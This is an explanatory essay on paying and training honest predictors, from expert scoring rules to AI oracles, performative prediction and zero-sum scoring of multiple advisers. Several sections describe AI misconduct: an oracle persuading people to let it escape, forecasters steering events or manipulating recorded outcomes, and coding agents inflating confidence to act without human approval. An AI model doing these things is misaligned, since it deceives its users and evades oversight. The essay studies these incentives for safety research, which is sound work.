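A principal who sees only the result of the action she takes can still learn more than its expected utility if the expert doesn't know what she values. She asks him for the full distribution of outcomes under every action and uses her own utility function to calculate each action's expected utility. She takes the action with the highest expected utility, m, and pays him by a rule such as my − m²/2, where y is the utility she actually gets. Honesty is optimal for him whatever her utility function is, so it is also optimal when he is unsure which one she has.

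Because the expert is uncertain about the principal's utilities, false predictions that used to leave his expected pay unchanged now lower it. When he knew that a loss, a small profit and a large profit were worth 0, 6 and 12 to the principal, he could replace solar's even chance of a loss or a large profit with the prediction (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and expect the same pay, because both have an expected utility of 6.

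Now suppose he thinks the company may value a small profit at either 4 or 8. Solar is still worth 6, since it never yields a small profit. But the company will calculate 5 from the false prediction in the first case and 7 in the second. Either way, he expects 17.5 instead of 18. To avoid the penalty, he would need a false prediction that gives the right expected utility under both utility functions.

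In general, if he believes P and predicts p for the action taken, the lie costs him on average

½ E[(Σ(p − P)u)²]

where the average E runs over the utility functions he thinks possible. This is zero only if the false prediction has the right expected utility under all of them. If his uncertainty is broad enough that no false prediction passes this test, he has a strict incentive to report the whole distribution.

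If the expert doesn't know the company's utility function, the other rows of his table may also be tested. For example, if the company values a small profit at 10, wind's 2/3 chance of one makes it worth about 6.7, which beats solar. An expert who thinks this possible knows that the company may choose wind and test his forecast for it. His uncertainty about the company's choice replaces the random draw in the 2014 scheme, but the company never has to take an action that it considers worse. His forecasts for projects that lose under every utility function he considers possible remain untested.

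The 2020 limit still applies to any fixed utility function that the expert knows. The extra information is therefore reliable only to the extent that the company keeps its utility function secret, and an expert who watches it make several decisions will learn what it values. If he thinks a small profit is worth either 5.9 or 6.1, the lie about solar costs him barely 0.001. The company should also commit to its utility function in advance, perhaps in a sealed envelope, so that it can't later choose one that lowers his fee.

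### When the expert must pay for research

A tiny share is enough if the expert already has his information, but the size of the share matters if he has to do research first. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* considers a company that hires business school staff to study its options. The company doesn't know what they could find out or at what cost, and it can't check how hard they worked.

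A payment's regret is the gap between what the company earns after paying the experts and what it would have earned if it could order the best research itself and pay only the cost. The goal is to find the payment with the smallest worst-case regret. When the value of the best uninformed choice is set to zero, that payment is half the profit for a single expert.

Suppose a study would raise expected profit by 10. An expert with a given share does the study only if his part of the gain covers the cost, which leaves two bad cases for the company:

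| Expert's share | Regret if the study is free | Regret if it costs slightly too much for him |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | almost 9 |
| 50% | 5 | almost 5 |
| 90% | 9 | almost 1 |

If the study is free, the company gives away part of a gain it could have kept. If the study costs slightly more than the expert's share of the gain, he doesn't do it, and the company loses a study worth paying for. An even split minimizes the larger of the two losses.

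Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no other payment does as well in the worst case, leaving aside outcomes that the expert predicted were impossible. Paying for predictions as well as results doesn't improve the guarantee, and neither does choosing an action at random.

They also cite an earlier result of theirs that counts against accuracy bonuses and rising share prices. Only a plain percentage secures honest recommendations without sometimes making the expert prefer research that is irrelevant to the decision. For example, suppose the expert is paid my − m²/2 and solar is worth 6 on present knowledge. Wind is probably worth 2 but has a one in four chance of being worth 7. One study would reveal whether solar is really worth 4 or 8, which are equally likely, and another would reveal the value of wind. The solar study can't change the decision, because solar is worth at least 4 and wind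 is worth only 3.25 on average, but it raises the expert's expected pay from 18 to 20. The wind study is worth 0.25 to the company but raises his expected pay only to about 19.6. If both studies cost the same, he does the solar study. With a plain percentage, he would gain nothing from that study.

Half the profit is a lot to pay for advice, and the share is that high because the company is assumed to know so little. If the company knows that the research costs at most 1 per cent of what it is worth, paying a tenth of the profit is enough to leave the company with at least 81 per cent of the value. This follows from a bound that Oesterheld and Conitzer extend from work by the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gabriel Carroll. An expert paid a percentage would also owe the company a share of the loss if his research showed that every project would lose money, so he may want to withdraw. This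 problem does not arise if the company can always decline to invest.

With n experts, the company gets the best guarantee by giving each of them 1/(n + 1) of the profit, but it may still lose up to n/(n + 1) of the value of the best research. With nine experts, each would receive a tenth of the profit, and the loss could reach 90 per cent. This guarantee assumes that the experts settle on a pattern of research that suits the company, since each may do nothing if he expects the others to do nothing.

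The guarantee improves if the company knows that its experts are alike. Suppose they can all do the same studies at the same cost, and every piece of research is either essential to the result or redundant. For three experts, the best shares are then 6/17, 3/17 and 2/17, and the worst-case regret falls from 75 to about 65 per cent. The shares are unequal, although the experts are identical, because giving all three enough to cover an expensive study would cost the company too much when research is cheap. The company therefore gives a large share to only one.

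## From paid experts to trained predictors

Developers routinely train forecasting systems on proper scoring rules. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that the loss for training a language model to predict the next word is the negative of the logarithmic score. A theorem about paying a consultant may therefore also apply to a machine, with the training score in place of the fee. This matters for AI safety because one proposal for controlling very capable systems is to restrict them to making predictions.

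### Oracles

An AI oracle is a system that can act only by answering questions, but its answers also affect the world. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst case, in which the oracle gets its highest possible reward if it escapes human control, and at least one answer it could give would persuade people to let it out. An oracle that maximises its reward would give that answer, however well its users reward accuracy.

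Their main remedy is the counterfactual oracle. With some small probability, a random device decides that nobody will read the oracle's answer. In that case an automatic system waits for the event and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule. Otherwise the oracle receives nothing and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. Its best answer is therefore an honest forecast of what would happen if nobody read the forecast. McCarthy's condition, that the forecaster cannot influence the event, holds again whenever the oracle is rewarded.

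Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company earned a fixed amount if its forecast went unread, and 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the forecast if investors saw it. For a company that would otherwise have earned 6, a published forecast of 6 therefore led to a profit of 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones. Only a published forecast of 10.5 would have come true for this company, and the training did not reward the network for finding that number.

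A principal choosing between actions can use a counterfactual oracle, but she still has to act at random sometimes. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment when the answer goes unread. A company asking about solar and wind would likewise have to build one of them without advice when the answer goes unread, sometimes solar and sometimes wind. This is the same random choice that Chen and colleagues use, but limited to the cases where nobody has read the report.

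Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of answers that its users believe are safe. To find out which research project to fund, they suggest funding the oracle's choice and another project drawn at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. This gives the oracle a share in the project's success, measured against the random project, instead of rewarding it for accuracy. Three years later, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that honest recommendations require a similar reward.

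### When a forecast changes the event

Advice to a decision maker is one kind of performative prediction, and the published profit forecasts are another. Let h(p) be the probabilities a forecaster believes hold after he publicly announces probabilities p. In the classical problem h is constant, but in a decision problem it jumps whenever a change in the report changes the principal's action. A forecast is a fixed point if h(p) = p, meaning that it is correct given that he has made it. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty, and call a forecast performatively optimal if it has the highest expected score, counting its own effects.

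The two can differ widely. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the announced chance of a run is p, the true chance becomes

h(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Three forecasts are fixed points: 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Under the quadratic score, they compare with a forecast of certainty as follows:

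| Announced chance of a run | True chance afterwards | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

The forecast with the highest expected score is that a bank run is certain. That forecast is false, and making it almost guarantees the run. A forecast of 10 per cent would have been correct, and the bank would probably have survived.

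Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule fails in this way for some h, even when there is only one fixed point and the world dampens the forecast's influence. If h is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the optimal forecast is almost never a fixed point, except possibly when it rules out some outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown that proper rules can reward forecasters for manipulating yes-or-no events. It also proposed a class of rules that avoids this problem in a model where the user can also audit forecasts.

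How large is the error? Suppose that raising the announced chance of a yes-or-no event by one percentage point raises the true chance by α points. If α is below one half, setting the slope of the expected quadratic score to zero gives

p − h(p) = α(p − ½)

whenever the optimal forecast is short of certainty. The forecaster exaggerates away from even odds, in proportion to his influence. If α is 0.2 and the only fixed point is 70 per cent, he announces about 77 per cent and the true chance is about 71. If α is above one half, the optimal forecast is always certainty one way or the other.

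A different scoring rule can shrink the error. For any proper rule with a smooth honest score, the error is at most the forecast's influence times the steepness of the honest score, divided by its curvature. For two outcomes, an exponential honest score can make this bound as small as the principal likes, but accuracy then matters far more at some probabilities than at others. With an influence of one half and a permitted error of 0.01, the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct lowers the expected score about 360 times as much for an error near 2/3 as for the same error near 1/2. A system trained on such a score might learn very little about events near even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that every rule with a small error has a similar imbalance, and that with three or more outcomes no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

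They also simulated forecasts of five outcomes in 948 randomly generated worlds. The average distance between the optimal forecast and the truth (the square root of the summed squared errors) was 0.10, and the middle half of the cases lay between 0.04 and 0.14. These figures illustrate the problem but don't measure its size in practice, because the forecast alone determined the odds in these worlds. A real forecast is usually one influence among many.

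*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains why the direction of the error could be dangerous. A capable predictor that maximises accuracy has an incentive to make the world more predictable, and the paper notes that living people are harder to predict than dead ones. People would refuse to carry out a plan that was forecast to end in disaster, but this gives the predictor an incentive to find predictable futures that look good to the forecast's readers. Even a forecast of an obviously bad outcome can sometimes fulfil itself. If a trusted model predicts that share prices will fall, each investor does better by selling, although all would prefer that nobody sold.

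### The case against a neutral paid reporter

One response is to ask for a forecast for each action, as in the solar and wind table. If the forecast affects the world only through the choice of project, it can't change the odds within either row. But it can still change which row comes true, and so the decision problem of 2010 returns. The ideal adviser would be a neutral reporter. The 2020 theorem implies that no payment can produce one under the conditions it assumes:

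1. The principal always takes the best-looking action and pays one expert on one result. If the payment is proper, an honest expert whose recommended action is worth m expects F(m), and he holds f(m) shares, where f is the slope of F.
2. If he has a strict incentive to recommend the best action, F must rise with m. He then ranks the actions exactly as the principal's own utility ranks them, so his recommendations are the same as those of someone who cared about her utility for its own sake.
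3. A neutral reporter needs the same honest score for every action, so F must be constant.
4. The slope of a constant is zero. He then holds no shares and receives a fixed fee, and he loses nothing by recommending the worst action or inventing its expected utility.

A principal with one expert therefore can't have neutrality, a strict incentive for honest advice, and a commitment to take whatever looks best all at once. If she pays a plain percentage, the expert resembles an agent with her goals in every situation, because his expected pay is a fixed fraction of her expected utility. With rising share prices, he resembles such an agent less closely, because he also gains from irrelevant research.

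Hubinger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion informally in a footnote. If designers could specify which outcomes were desirable, they could reward forecasts that brought those outcomes about. But they would then be building an agent, which the predictor was supposed to replace.

Each of the main ways of paying gives a score-maximising expert a different goal:

| Payment | Honest score depends on | Strict incentive for honesty about | Reason to steer the choice |
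|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score, best-action rule | How predictable the chosen action is | The chosen action's outcome | Toward the most predictable action |
| Shares, best-action rule | Expected utility of the chosen action | The best action and, if share prices rise, its expected utility | Toward the highest measured utility |
| Fixed fee | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| Random choice, inverse-probability scores | How predictable all the actions are together | Every action's outcome | None |

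Random choice achieves neutrality, but the principal has to give up the best-action rule. The two-trial score of Boeken and colleagues is neutral and lets the principal keep that rule, but it works only for actions the principal can repeat.

The expert is neutral in this sense only about which of the listed actions the company chooses. Under random choice, he still earns more if solar and wind both become easier to predict, so he would have a reason to bring this about if he could, such as by persuading the company to consider only projects with predictable outcomes.

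### What a share in measured utility rewards

A payment can depend only on a number that someone records, so a predictor paid in proportion to the principal's utility shares her goals only to the extent that the recorded utility is accurate. Suppose a company pays an adviser a tenth of the utility it reports. Solar is worth 6 and wind is worth 4, but the wind operator's accounts overstate its results so much that the company will report 8 for wind. The adviser expects 0.6 from solar and 0.8 from wind, so he recommends wind, and his advice is honest with respect to reported utility.

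A share therefore rewards anything that raises the recorded number, which includes good advice but also better management of the project, a change in the accounting rules, or pressure on the person who writes the report. Hudson (2024) notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that share payments can fail when outcomes change the principal's utility function or her ability to report honestly. For example, if a patient's satisfaction rating determines a medical adviser's payment, the adviser would gain by recommending a drug that leaves the patient content with any result.

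A larger share helps to outweigh an adviser's outside interests, but it also makes tampering more profitable. If raising the recorded utility by 20 costs an adviser 1, he gains from doing it with a 10 per cent share, which pays him an extra 2, but not with a 1 per cent share, which pays him only an extra 0.2.

Auditors and courts deter human consultants from tampering. An AI adviser may face weaker restraints, and it can influence the principal through their conversation. Armstrong and O'Rourke let the judgement of which research project did better be entirely subjective, which would reward an oracle for impressing the judge. They limit this risk by restricting what the oracle can say.

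Accuracy scores also create a reason to tamper, since a predictor could gain by making the recorded result match its forecast. The counterfactual oracle is safe only if nobody can manipulate the automatic system that scores it. But accuracy scores are more practical than shares in one way, because the principal doesn't have to write down her utility function. Hudson considers this important for AI because specifying what people value is one of the hardest parts of alignment.

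### Does training produce a score maximiser?

The argument so far assumes an expert who works out which report pays best and then gives it, but a trained network may not do this. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computations preceded it during training, and that this doesn't imply the trained system will represent reward or seek it. A network rewarded for accurate forecasts might have learned to forecast without learning to seek reward.

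*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward that provides an exact small-scale example. A model assigns probabilities to several options and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Its reward is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability it gave that option. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, makes an option more likely after a positive reward and less likely after a negative one. On average, its updates equal half the updates that would directly improve the quadratic score, so training pushes the model toward honest probabilities.

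But honesty doesn't maximise this reward. Suppose one of two options is right 90 per cent of the time. If the model gives it a probability of 0.9, its average reward is zero. If it gives 0.7, its average reward is

0.7 × (0.9 − 0.7) + 0.3 × (0.1 − 0.3) = 0.08

Training still settles on 0.9, because each update treats the reward as a fixed number even though the reward formula contains the model's own probability. Training therefore doesn't produce the forecast that earns the most.

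The same kind of detail determines whether training teaches a predictor to use its influence. Consider a yes-or-no event under the quadratic score, with announced chance p and true chance h(p). Supervised learning looks at the outcome that occurred and asks how a slightly different forecast would have scored on that same outcome. Its average push on p is

4(h(p) − p)

which vanishes only when the forecast is correct. A method that increases the expected score itself, taking into account that a different forecast might have led to a different outcome, pushes by

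4(h(p) − p) + 2h′(p)(2p − 1)

The additional term is the forecast's influence on the event, h′(p), multiplied by the score after a yes minus the score after a no. When p is above one half, a yes scores higher, so the term favours forecasts that make a yes more likely.

In the bank example, supervised learning drifts down to 10 per cent if its initial forecast is below 60 per cent, and up to 90 if it is above. Both are honest forecasts, and chance determines which one it reaches. Reinforcement learning that tries enough different forecasts settles on predicting a run with certainty, which scores best. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, the general pattern is that gradient updates on each observed outcome lead to fixed points under suitable conditions, whereas policy gradients, the usual method of reinforcement learning, lead toward performatively optimal forecasts.

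If the outcomes have already happened, h is constant and the additional term is zero. Reinforcement learning on old questions therefore rewards a forecaster for influence no more than supervised learning does. Any such reward depends on whether the forecast can affect the event before training records the score.

Hudson lists four ways in which steering could arise even if nobody trains a model on the effects of its forecasts:

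- The model might search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the highest expected score, because its designers built it that way or because it learned to.
- Selection might act on whole models. Developers who keep the best-scoring variants, or customers who buy from the forecaster with the best record, could favour steering without ever computing a gradient.
- A model trained only on historical data might generalise in an unwanted way once it knows that people act on its forecasts.
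- Developers might build powerful models by some process other than gradient updates.

Selection needs the fewest assumptions about what happens inside the model. In the earlier example where solar and wind both had poor prospects, a forecaster that talked the company out of the better project scored higher on average than an honest one. A company that kept the higher-scoring model would therefore keep the manipulator, even if that model had no goal and was biased against wind by accident. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly warn that automated searches for better learning algorithms could favour ones that exploit their influence if the search rewards the total score over a long run.

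The danger from generalisation is harder to assess, because the training data alone don't determine what a model will do when its forecasts begin to influence events. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the model's own forecasts never influenced its historical training data, so training didn't teach it to take such effects into account. But training didn't teach it to ignore them either, since the data contained no case in which its forecast should have affected the outcome but didn't. The data did contain many examples of people reasoning about how others would react to a prediction.

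### Forecasters trained on real events

Researchers have begun to train language models on the scores discussed here. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that reads about a coming event, states a probability, and receives the negative squared error of that probability as its reward. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that one 14-billion-parameter model trained on proper scores matched the reported accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated, meaning that events it called 70 per cent likely happened closer to 70 per cent of the time. The survey also reports that adding the squared-error score to a reward for correct answers improves both accuracy and calibration. *Narrow Decision Models* notes that rewarding only correct answers should make a model overconfident.

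Two projects from October 2026 add web research to the task. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), agents search for evidence on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and receive a reward of one minus the squared error. The paper selects questions with a market price between 10 and 90 per cent and sets the forecasting date 7 to 90 days before the answer became known. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains agents on resolved questions, using the negative squared error as the score and summing it over several forecast dates.

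Neither kind of training could have rewarded agents for steering events, since the events were over before the agents made their forecasts. *Do Your Own Research* guarded against agents finding the answer on the web by blocking prediction-market sites, removing material published after the forecasting date, and having another language model check each search result for hints about the outcome. *AlphaBet* proves that maximising the forecasting reward is equivalent to closing two gaps, one in the information the agent gathers and one in how it reports what it knows. The proof applies only to events the agent can't affect, because otherwise the agent could also raise its score by changing the event.

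*FutureWorld* (2026) comes closer to the conditions for steering. Its agents forecast events that are still open and receive the negative squared error once the result is known. The researchers saved the model on each of eight consecutive days of training, then tested the saved versions on the same 500 questions and found that the forecasts had improved. The test measured accuracy and the squared-error score, so we can't tell from it whether any forecast changed an event. That seems unlikely, because few people would be in a position to act on forecasts made inside a training run.

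These systems show that training on proper scores can produce better forecasters, but they don't test the incentive problem. A direct test would base real decisions on forecasts, withhold some forecasts at random, and check whether continued training made the decisions more predictable or worse for the people making them.

### Confidence reports that win approval

AI agents that act on their own already face a closely related incentive. A coding agent might have to state how confident it is in a change, and the system might let it proceed without human approval only if the figure is high enough. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* analyses an agent that earns a reward for accurate confidence and another for acting without supervision. If the agent reports r when its true chance of success is p, its payoff is

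−C(r − p)² + A × (task reward if approved)

apart from a term it can't influence. C and A are the weights on the two rewards. With a fixed approval threshold t and a task reward of 1, an agent whose honest report would fall short gains from inflating it whenever

A > C(t − p)²

If approval requires 90 per cent confidence and the true chance is 70 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.04C, so honest reporting is the best strategy only if accuracy carries more than 25 times as much weight as autonomy. If the approval rule is gradual rather than a threshold, any reward for autonomy moves the best report at least slightly above the true chance.

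Inflated claims take time to detect. By the paper's bound, about 150 observed results are enough to tell whether an agent that claims a 90 per cent success rate really succeeds only 70 per cent of the time, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error either way. This number grows with the inverse square of the gap between the claimed and actual rates, so halving the gap quadruples it.

The main theorem states that an agent can't always combine choosing the most useful action, reporting its confidence accurately and acting without approval if some useful actions have true chances of success below the threshold. The Finnish team behind it tested the analysis in 540 configurations by sampling several answers from a language model and keeping the one with the highest score. The results matched the team's five predictions and held for two other model families. The experiment shows what such a reward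 favours, but not that a model trained on it would plan to win autonomy. The paper describes its theoretical model as an account of the incentives on the training process, which need not match the agent's reasoning.

One proposed solution is to have one component choose the action and a separate critic, rewarded only for accuracy, report the confidence. This removes the reward for autonomy, but it works only if the critic is scored on every task. A blocked task produces no result to score, so the problem of 2010 returns. Suppose an action has a 95 per cent chance of success. If the critic reports 95 per cent, its expected squared-error penalty is about 0.05. If it reports 89 per cent, the system blocks the task and the critic receives no penalty.

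### Scientist AI

Some researchers want to avoid rewarding a predictor for consequences at all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. They argue that the greatest danger comes from combining high intelligence with goals and the means to pursue them, and that much of the benefit of AI requires only the intelligence. Their system would combine a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. It could help human scientists with their research, or serve as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm.

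This design trains the system to give the probabilities that follow from the data by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. This target stays the same whatever people later do with the answers. More computing power should bring the system closer to it, whereas a more powerful reward maximiser may find better ways to exploit its reward. An explicit measure of uncertainty should also make the system cautious when several theories fit the data but disagree about the danger.

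The 2020 theorem doesn't rule out a predictor that is neutral because of how it learned. The theorem concerns what a payment can guarantee about an expert who maximises that payment, and the Scientist AI receives no payment that depends on which action people choose.

It is hard to know whether the guardrail has learned what its developers intended. When it blocks an action, nobody finds out whether the action would have caused harm, so its most important forecasts can't be checked against outcomes. If developers retrain it and score it only on the results of the actions it allowed, they give it the same incentive as the critic that blocks uncertain tasks. The guardrail must also continue to disregard its own influence once people rely on it, a property that Hubinger and colleagues call consequence-blindness. They doubt that anyone can yet specify this property fully, because a forecast can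 affect its own accuracy through the people who read it, through other AI systems that anticipate it, and through the questions people ask next. They are also unsure whether realistic training would favour a predictor with this property.

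## Several advisers: from shares to zero-sum competition, 2020 to 2026

Suppose the company consults two people about its next power plant. An engineer has tested the turbines and a lawyer has read the draft subsidy law. Neither alone can tell which project is best, because that also depends on what the other knows.

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend their model to this case by assuming that the experts start from the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence each has seen since, so they would agree if they pooled their evidence. The engineer treats the lawyer's report like the wind survey in the single-expert model. He predicts what the lawyer will report, recommends one project for each possible report, and buys shares that pay only if the lawyer makes that report. The lawyer does the same for each thing the engineer might report. The company uses both reports to choose which project to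 build. If one expert is honest, the other cannot gain by lying.

### Why shares are still necessary

Theorem 6.1 shows that any other procedure must pay in a similar way if the experts' information is "generic". Information is generic when an expert's own evidence could still imply any belief about the other experts' evidence and the results of each project, whatever the others have reported.

The procedure can be a market, a meeting or a questionnaire, as long as it has an equilibrium in which the company always picks the best project given everyone's evidence. In an equilibrium, no participant gains by changing only their own behaviour. So with the lawyer's behaviour fixed, the engineer cannot raise his expected pay by acting as he would have if his tests had come out differently. His pay is therefore a proper decision scoring rule, and by the single-expert theorem it must consist of shares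 or a fixed sum.

One consequence is a ban on short selling. In a stock market, people who think a company is overvalued can profit by betting against it, which helps keep prices accurate. But an expert who had shorted one share would expect −6 if the company built solar and −4 if it built wind, so he would recommend wind, the worse project.

The company also cannot pay experts for how far they change its mind, as a prediction market does. Suppose everyone believes that solar is worth 6 and wind 4. The engineer's tests might confirm this or show that solar is worth only 2 and wind 6. Only the second result changes the decision, but the best project is worth 6 in both cases, so the engineer must expect the same pay, provided that both results imply the same beliefs about the lawyer's evidence. Under the payment my − m²/2, the engineer expects 18.

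As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, a payment with strict incentives therefore rewards experts whose evidence turns out to be worthless. The company could try to recover the 18 by charging every expert a fee of 18. But an engineer who honestly reported that the best project was worth only 5 would then expect to lose 5.5 (12.5 − 18 = −5.5), and an expert who feared such a finding might refuse the job.

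The only solution they see is to set each expert's terms in advance, according to how much the company would pay to learn what he is about to find out. An engineer whose tests are likely to affect the decision gets more shares than a lawyer whose reading probably won't, and someone whose evidence could not affect it gets nothing.

### When one expert's word is final

Oesterheld and Conitzer also give an example in which the condition fails. Expert 1 has an even chance of learning which action is best, and otherwise learns nothing. Expert 2 always knows the probabilities of every outcome under every action. If Expert 1 makes a recommendation, the principal follows it, pays him a share of her utility, and pays Expert 2 an ordinary quadratic score for predicting the result. Otherwise, the principal follows Expert 2's advice and pays him by a decision scoring rule.

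The quadratic score is safe in the first case because nothing Expert 2 reports can change the action. McCarthy's condition holds for him, so the principal can learn the whole distribution of outcomes, which no payment to a single adviser could secure. (Expert 1 should also keep his share when he is silent, since otherwise he would do better to guess.)

Real experts usually fall somewhere between this example and the generic case. Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that most experts could rule out some absurd reports by their colleagues, but they consider the generic case a useful model.

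### Paying for relative accuracy

Rubi Hudson, of the University of Toronto, took the opposite approach and assumed that all the advisers know the same things. Hudson described the idea in a forum post, developed it in a paper in December 2024, and published a revised version in 2025.

The revised version begins with the example of a hospital whose intensive care unit gives extra care to patients with a predicted risk of death above 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent risk without extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it. Hudson notes that a predictor that maximises its accuracy score will announce exactly 70 per cent for this patient. The patient then gets no extra care, so the risk stays at 90 per cent and the forecast is 20 points off. Any higher forecast would trigger extra care, which would lower the risk to 20 per cent and put the forecast at least 50 points off.

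Asking for separate forecasts with and without care does not help if there is only one predictor. The predictor can honestly report the 90 per cent risk of death without care and falsely claim that care would raise it. The hospital then withholds care, and the predictor earns a good score because a death that is 90 per cent likely is easier to predict than one that is 20 per cent likely.

Hudson's solution is to ask at least two predictors and pay each of them

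own accuracy score − average accuracy score of the others

counting only the forecasts for the action taken. The accuracy score can be any symmetric, strictly proper rule. The payments add up to zero, apart from any fixed fee. The principal also follows an "optimistic" version of the best-action rule. If the predictors disagree about an action, she believes the forecast she likes best, and then takes the action with the best prospects.

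Suppose Predictor B tells the hospital that the risk with care is 95 per cent, while Predictor A reports the true figure of 20 per cent. The hospital believes A and gives the care. B's forecast is then 75 percentage points too high, and B pays A for the difference.

### Why steering gains nothing

In Othman and Sandholm's example of 2010, a single expert gained by understating an action with a 0.5 chance of success so that the principal took one with a 0.25 chance. Call the two actions solar and wind. The table shows what happens to Adviser B under zero-sum scoring, with the same base-10 logarithmic score:

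| Reports | Company builds | B's accuracy score | A's accuracy score | B's expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | Solar | −0.301 | −0.301 | 0 |
| B gives solar 0.2, A is honest | Solar | −0.398 | −0.301 | −0.097 |
| B gives wind 0.55, A is honest | Wind | −0.325 | −0.244 | −0.081 |
| Both give solar 0.2 | Wind | −0.244 | −0.244 | 0 |

B can no longer talk solar down, because the company believes A. He can talk wind up, but then he is penalized for the exaggeration. In the last row, the two advisers together get the more predictable project built. Both score better on accuracy than in the first row, but the improvements cancel, so neither earns anything from them. Either could gain 0.097 by reporting solar honestly.

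Hudson proves this in general as Theorem 2. The proof first shows that every adviser's expected payment is zero in any equilibrium. An adviser who reports the truth about every action has the highest possible expected accuracy score for whichever action is taken, so he never expects to score below the others' average. Every adviser can therefore expect at least zero by doing this, and since the payments add up to zero, none can expect more in equilibrium.

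Suppose an adviser overstates a project so much that it looks better than the best one really is, and the company builds it. Another adviser can report that project honestly without changing the choice, since the company believes the exaggeration. The honest adviser then has the better score and expects a profit, which is impossible in equilibrium, so nobody overstates a project that far. If someone instead understates the best project, another adviser can report it honestly, which gets it built, and again expect a profit. So in every equilibrium the company builds the best project, and all advisers describe its outcomes honestly.

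Each adviser therefore has no stake in which of the listed actions the principal takes, because an honest report earns him a score of zero in every case. He has a strict incentive to report the whole distribution for the chosen action, and the principal does not have to choose at random or repeat the action.

The principal also doesn't need a utility function in the usual sense, only a consistent ranking of the possible distributions. With zero-sum scoring, even the council that preferred tossing a coin between two towns could get good advice if it listed the toss as one of its actions.

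### Other ways of combining the forecasts

The optimistic rule may be hard to follow when advisers disagree, since the principal has to ignore every forecast but the most favourable. Theorem 3 shows that she can average the forecasts instead if there are two advisers and her preferences satisfy the independence axiom, as expected-utility preferences do.

Averaging can fail with three advisers. Suppose solar has a 0.9 chance of success and wind 0.6, but all three advisers report zero for solar and 0.6 for wind. One adviser acting alone can raise solar's average to at most 1/3 and lower wind's to at least 0.4. The company builds wind whatever he reports, so he has no reason to change his report. Two advisers acting together could get solar built and profit from the third's false report. By Theorem 4, the result holds for any number of advisers if we consider only equilibria from which no group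 would want to depart.

None of these rules gives a strict incentive for honesty about rejected projects, though extreme lies can be risky. In the example with chances of 0.5 and 0.25, suppose A reports a far lower figure for wind. B can then report just above 0.5 for wind, get it built, and profit if his expected score is better than A's. Under the logarithmic score, B profits if A's figure is below about 8 per cent, so A can't report a figure that low in equilibrium. Under the quadratic score, B wouldn't profit even if A reported zero. Hudson notes that the choice of scoring rule affects how inaccurate these forecasts can be.

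Theorem 5 gives a stronger guarantee, that advisers will be honest about every row of the table. The principal takes an action that the advisers disagree about, if there is one, and otherwise takes the best action. This tests any false forecast, because an honest colleague's figure will differ from it. But a rounding error also counts as disagreement, so if two honest advisers differ by a tenth of a percentage point about a ruinous project and agree about everything else, the company has to build it.

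Under mild conditions, the principal can randomise only among the actions she finds acceptable and still give the advisers a strict incentive to be honest about all of those actions. This is safer than the method of Chen and colleagues, which required every action to have some chance of being chosen.

"Build solar" leaves open the site, the size and the supplier, and a forecast for it might influence those choices. The company can avoid this by listing each combination as a separate action. This can make the list long, but Hudson shows that the company can find the best action by repeatedly dividing the list in half and asking for forecasts of what would happen if the search continued in each half. Searching a thousand actions takes about ten rounds.

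### Is zero-sum scoring the only option?

Theorem 6 of the December 2024 paper is a uniqueness result. Any payment that treats outcomes and advisers symmetrically and achieves the aims of Theorem 2 must be zero-sum. The original definition concerned only what happens in equilibrium, so it allowed rules that differ only after reports nobody would make. The revised version excludes these by requiring strict honesty about whichever action is taken. It also allows an additional payment that depends only on the other advisers' forecasts, since this cannot affect an adviser's incentives. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in.

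Symmetry between outcomes matters here because it excludes shares, which pay more for outcomes the principal values more. In response to an early version of the proposal, Oesterheld objected that two equally informed predictors make a simpler scheme possible. One recommends an action and receives a share of the principal's utility. The other predicts the result of that action and receives an ordinary accuracy score. The first has a reason to pick the best action, and the second cannot influence the choice, so the principal gets both an honest recommendation and a full description of the action's prospects. The scheme works even if the two predictors have different beliefs.

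Hudson replied that the first predictor's pay requires a specified utility function. If designers could write one down properly, they could train an AI to maximise it and would not need predictors. Hudson adds in the paper that the predicted probabilities may be valuable in themselves.

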